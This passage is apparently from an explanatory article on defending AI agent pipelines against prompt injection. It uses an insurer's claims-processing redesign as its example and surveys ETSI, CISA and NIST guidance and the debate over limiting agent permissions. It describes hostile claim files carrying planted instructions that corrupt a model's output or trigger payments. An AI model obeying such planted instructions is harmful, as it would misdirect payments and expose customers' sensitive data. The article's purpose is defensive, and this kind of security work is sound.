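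Staff would then find the cause, fix it and run the original files through the corrected pipeline. They should do this in a copy of the pipeline that can't make payments, because the same claim could be paid twice and a hostile file could trigger the same attack again. Software can compare the old and new forms field by field and send any differences to a handler. Some differences will be harmless, since a model can give slightly different answers to the same file. Matching forms don't prove that a claim is safe, because an undetected instruction could corrupt the output both times.

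Payments already sent are harder to correct. The agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains. The insurer could follow that advice with little loss of efficiency by delaying automatic payments by one day.

### What official guidance asks for

David C aligned his advice with ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical specification on baseline cyber security for AI models and systems. He asks organisations to make developers aware of prompt injection, to design systems that limit its effects, to make attacks harder and to monitor for them. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can always reword them, and against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

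The guidance from the six agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is stricter about where to use agents. The agencies advise organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The insurer's original agent went against that advice because it handled medical letters and could search every policy. The redesigned pipeline still handles sensitive data, but its model only fills in a form and can't choose actions, so the pipeline is no longer an agent by the guidance's definition. Many of the same controls still make sense, though.

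NIST's newest guidance is less settled. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which classifies attacks and ways to reduce them, and it is accepting comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents should prove their identity and obtain authorisation. In May, Washington Technology reported that NIST had also begun developing sets of security controls for agents and other AI systems (*NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, 2026).

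*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers what to do when an agent misbehaves. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The ten practices include monitoring, preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before restarting. The agencies wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source", so it would not cover an agent that obeyed a planted instruction. The insurer could still use the same steps to stop and restart its pipeline.

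None of these documents is legally binding on the insurer by itself. The ten practices are explicitly voluntary, the six agencies word their controls as recommendations, and the NIST taxonomy is still a draft. The ETSI specification would bind the insurer only if a law, regulator or contract required it. Laws on data protection and insurance still apply, whether a person or a model reads the claims. After a breach, a regulator might ask why the insurer had ignored widely published advice.

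### Do tight limits defeat the purpose of an agent?

The usual objection to these limits is that they take away what makes an agent useful, which is its ability to combine information and act on it. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people don't yet appreciate how much avoiding the trifecta restricts agents. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, describes security leaders struggling to prevent harm from agents with too much privilege. Meta agrees that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit within its rule.

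The objection is strong for a general assistant that has to read strangers' emails, search private files and send replies without supervision. Removing any one of those abilities would stop it from doing part of its job, and the test results for CaMeL and FIDES show that the loss can be large.

The case for broad permissions is much weaker for a pipeline that processes similar files in bulk. The insurer saves time mainly because a model can read 100,000 claims and extract the facts. It doesn't need the model to choose which customer's policy to open or which bank account to pay, since ordinary software can do both more reliably. Cline's maintainers wanted help answering bug reports, and their agent could have given most of that help without running commands. It couldn't have tested reported bugs, but an isolated copy of the code could have restored that ability.

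The insurer can also keep a flexible agent for work that doesn't expose it to text written by outsiders. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent with access to internal systems, protected by a filter that checks who wrote everything the agent reads. A claims handler could have an assistant that works with policy records, staff notes and the numbers and choices on completed forms, but not with the claimants' own words. The handler would still have to read some files personally, such as the claims marked "other", which takes time that an unrestricted agent might have saved. If the insurer can't spare that time or accept the risk of an unrestricted agent, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model.
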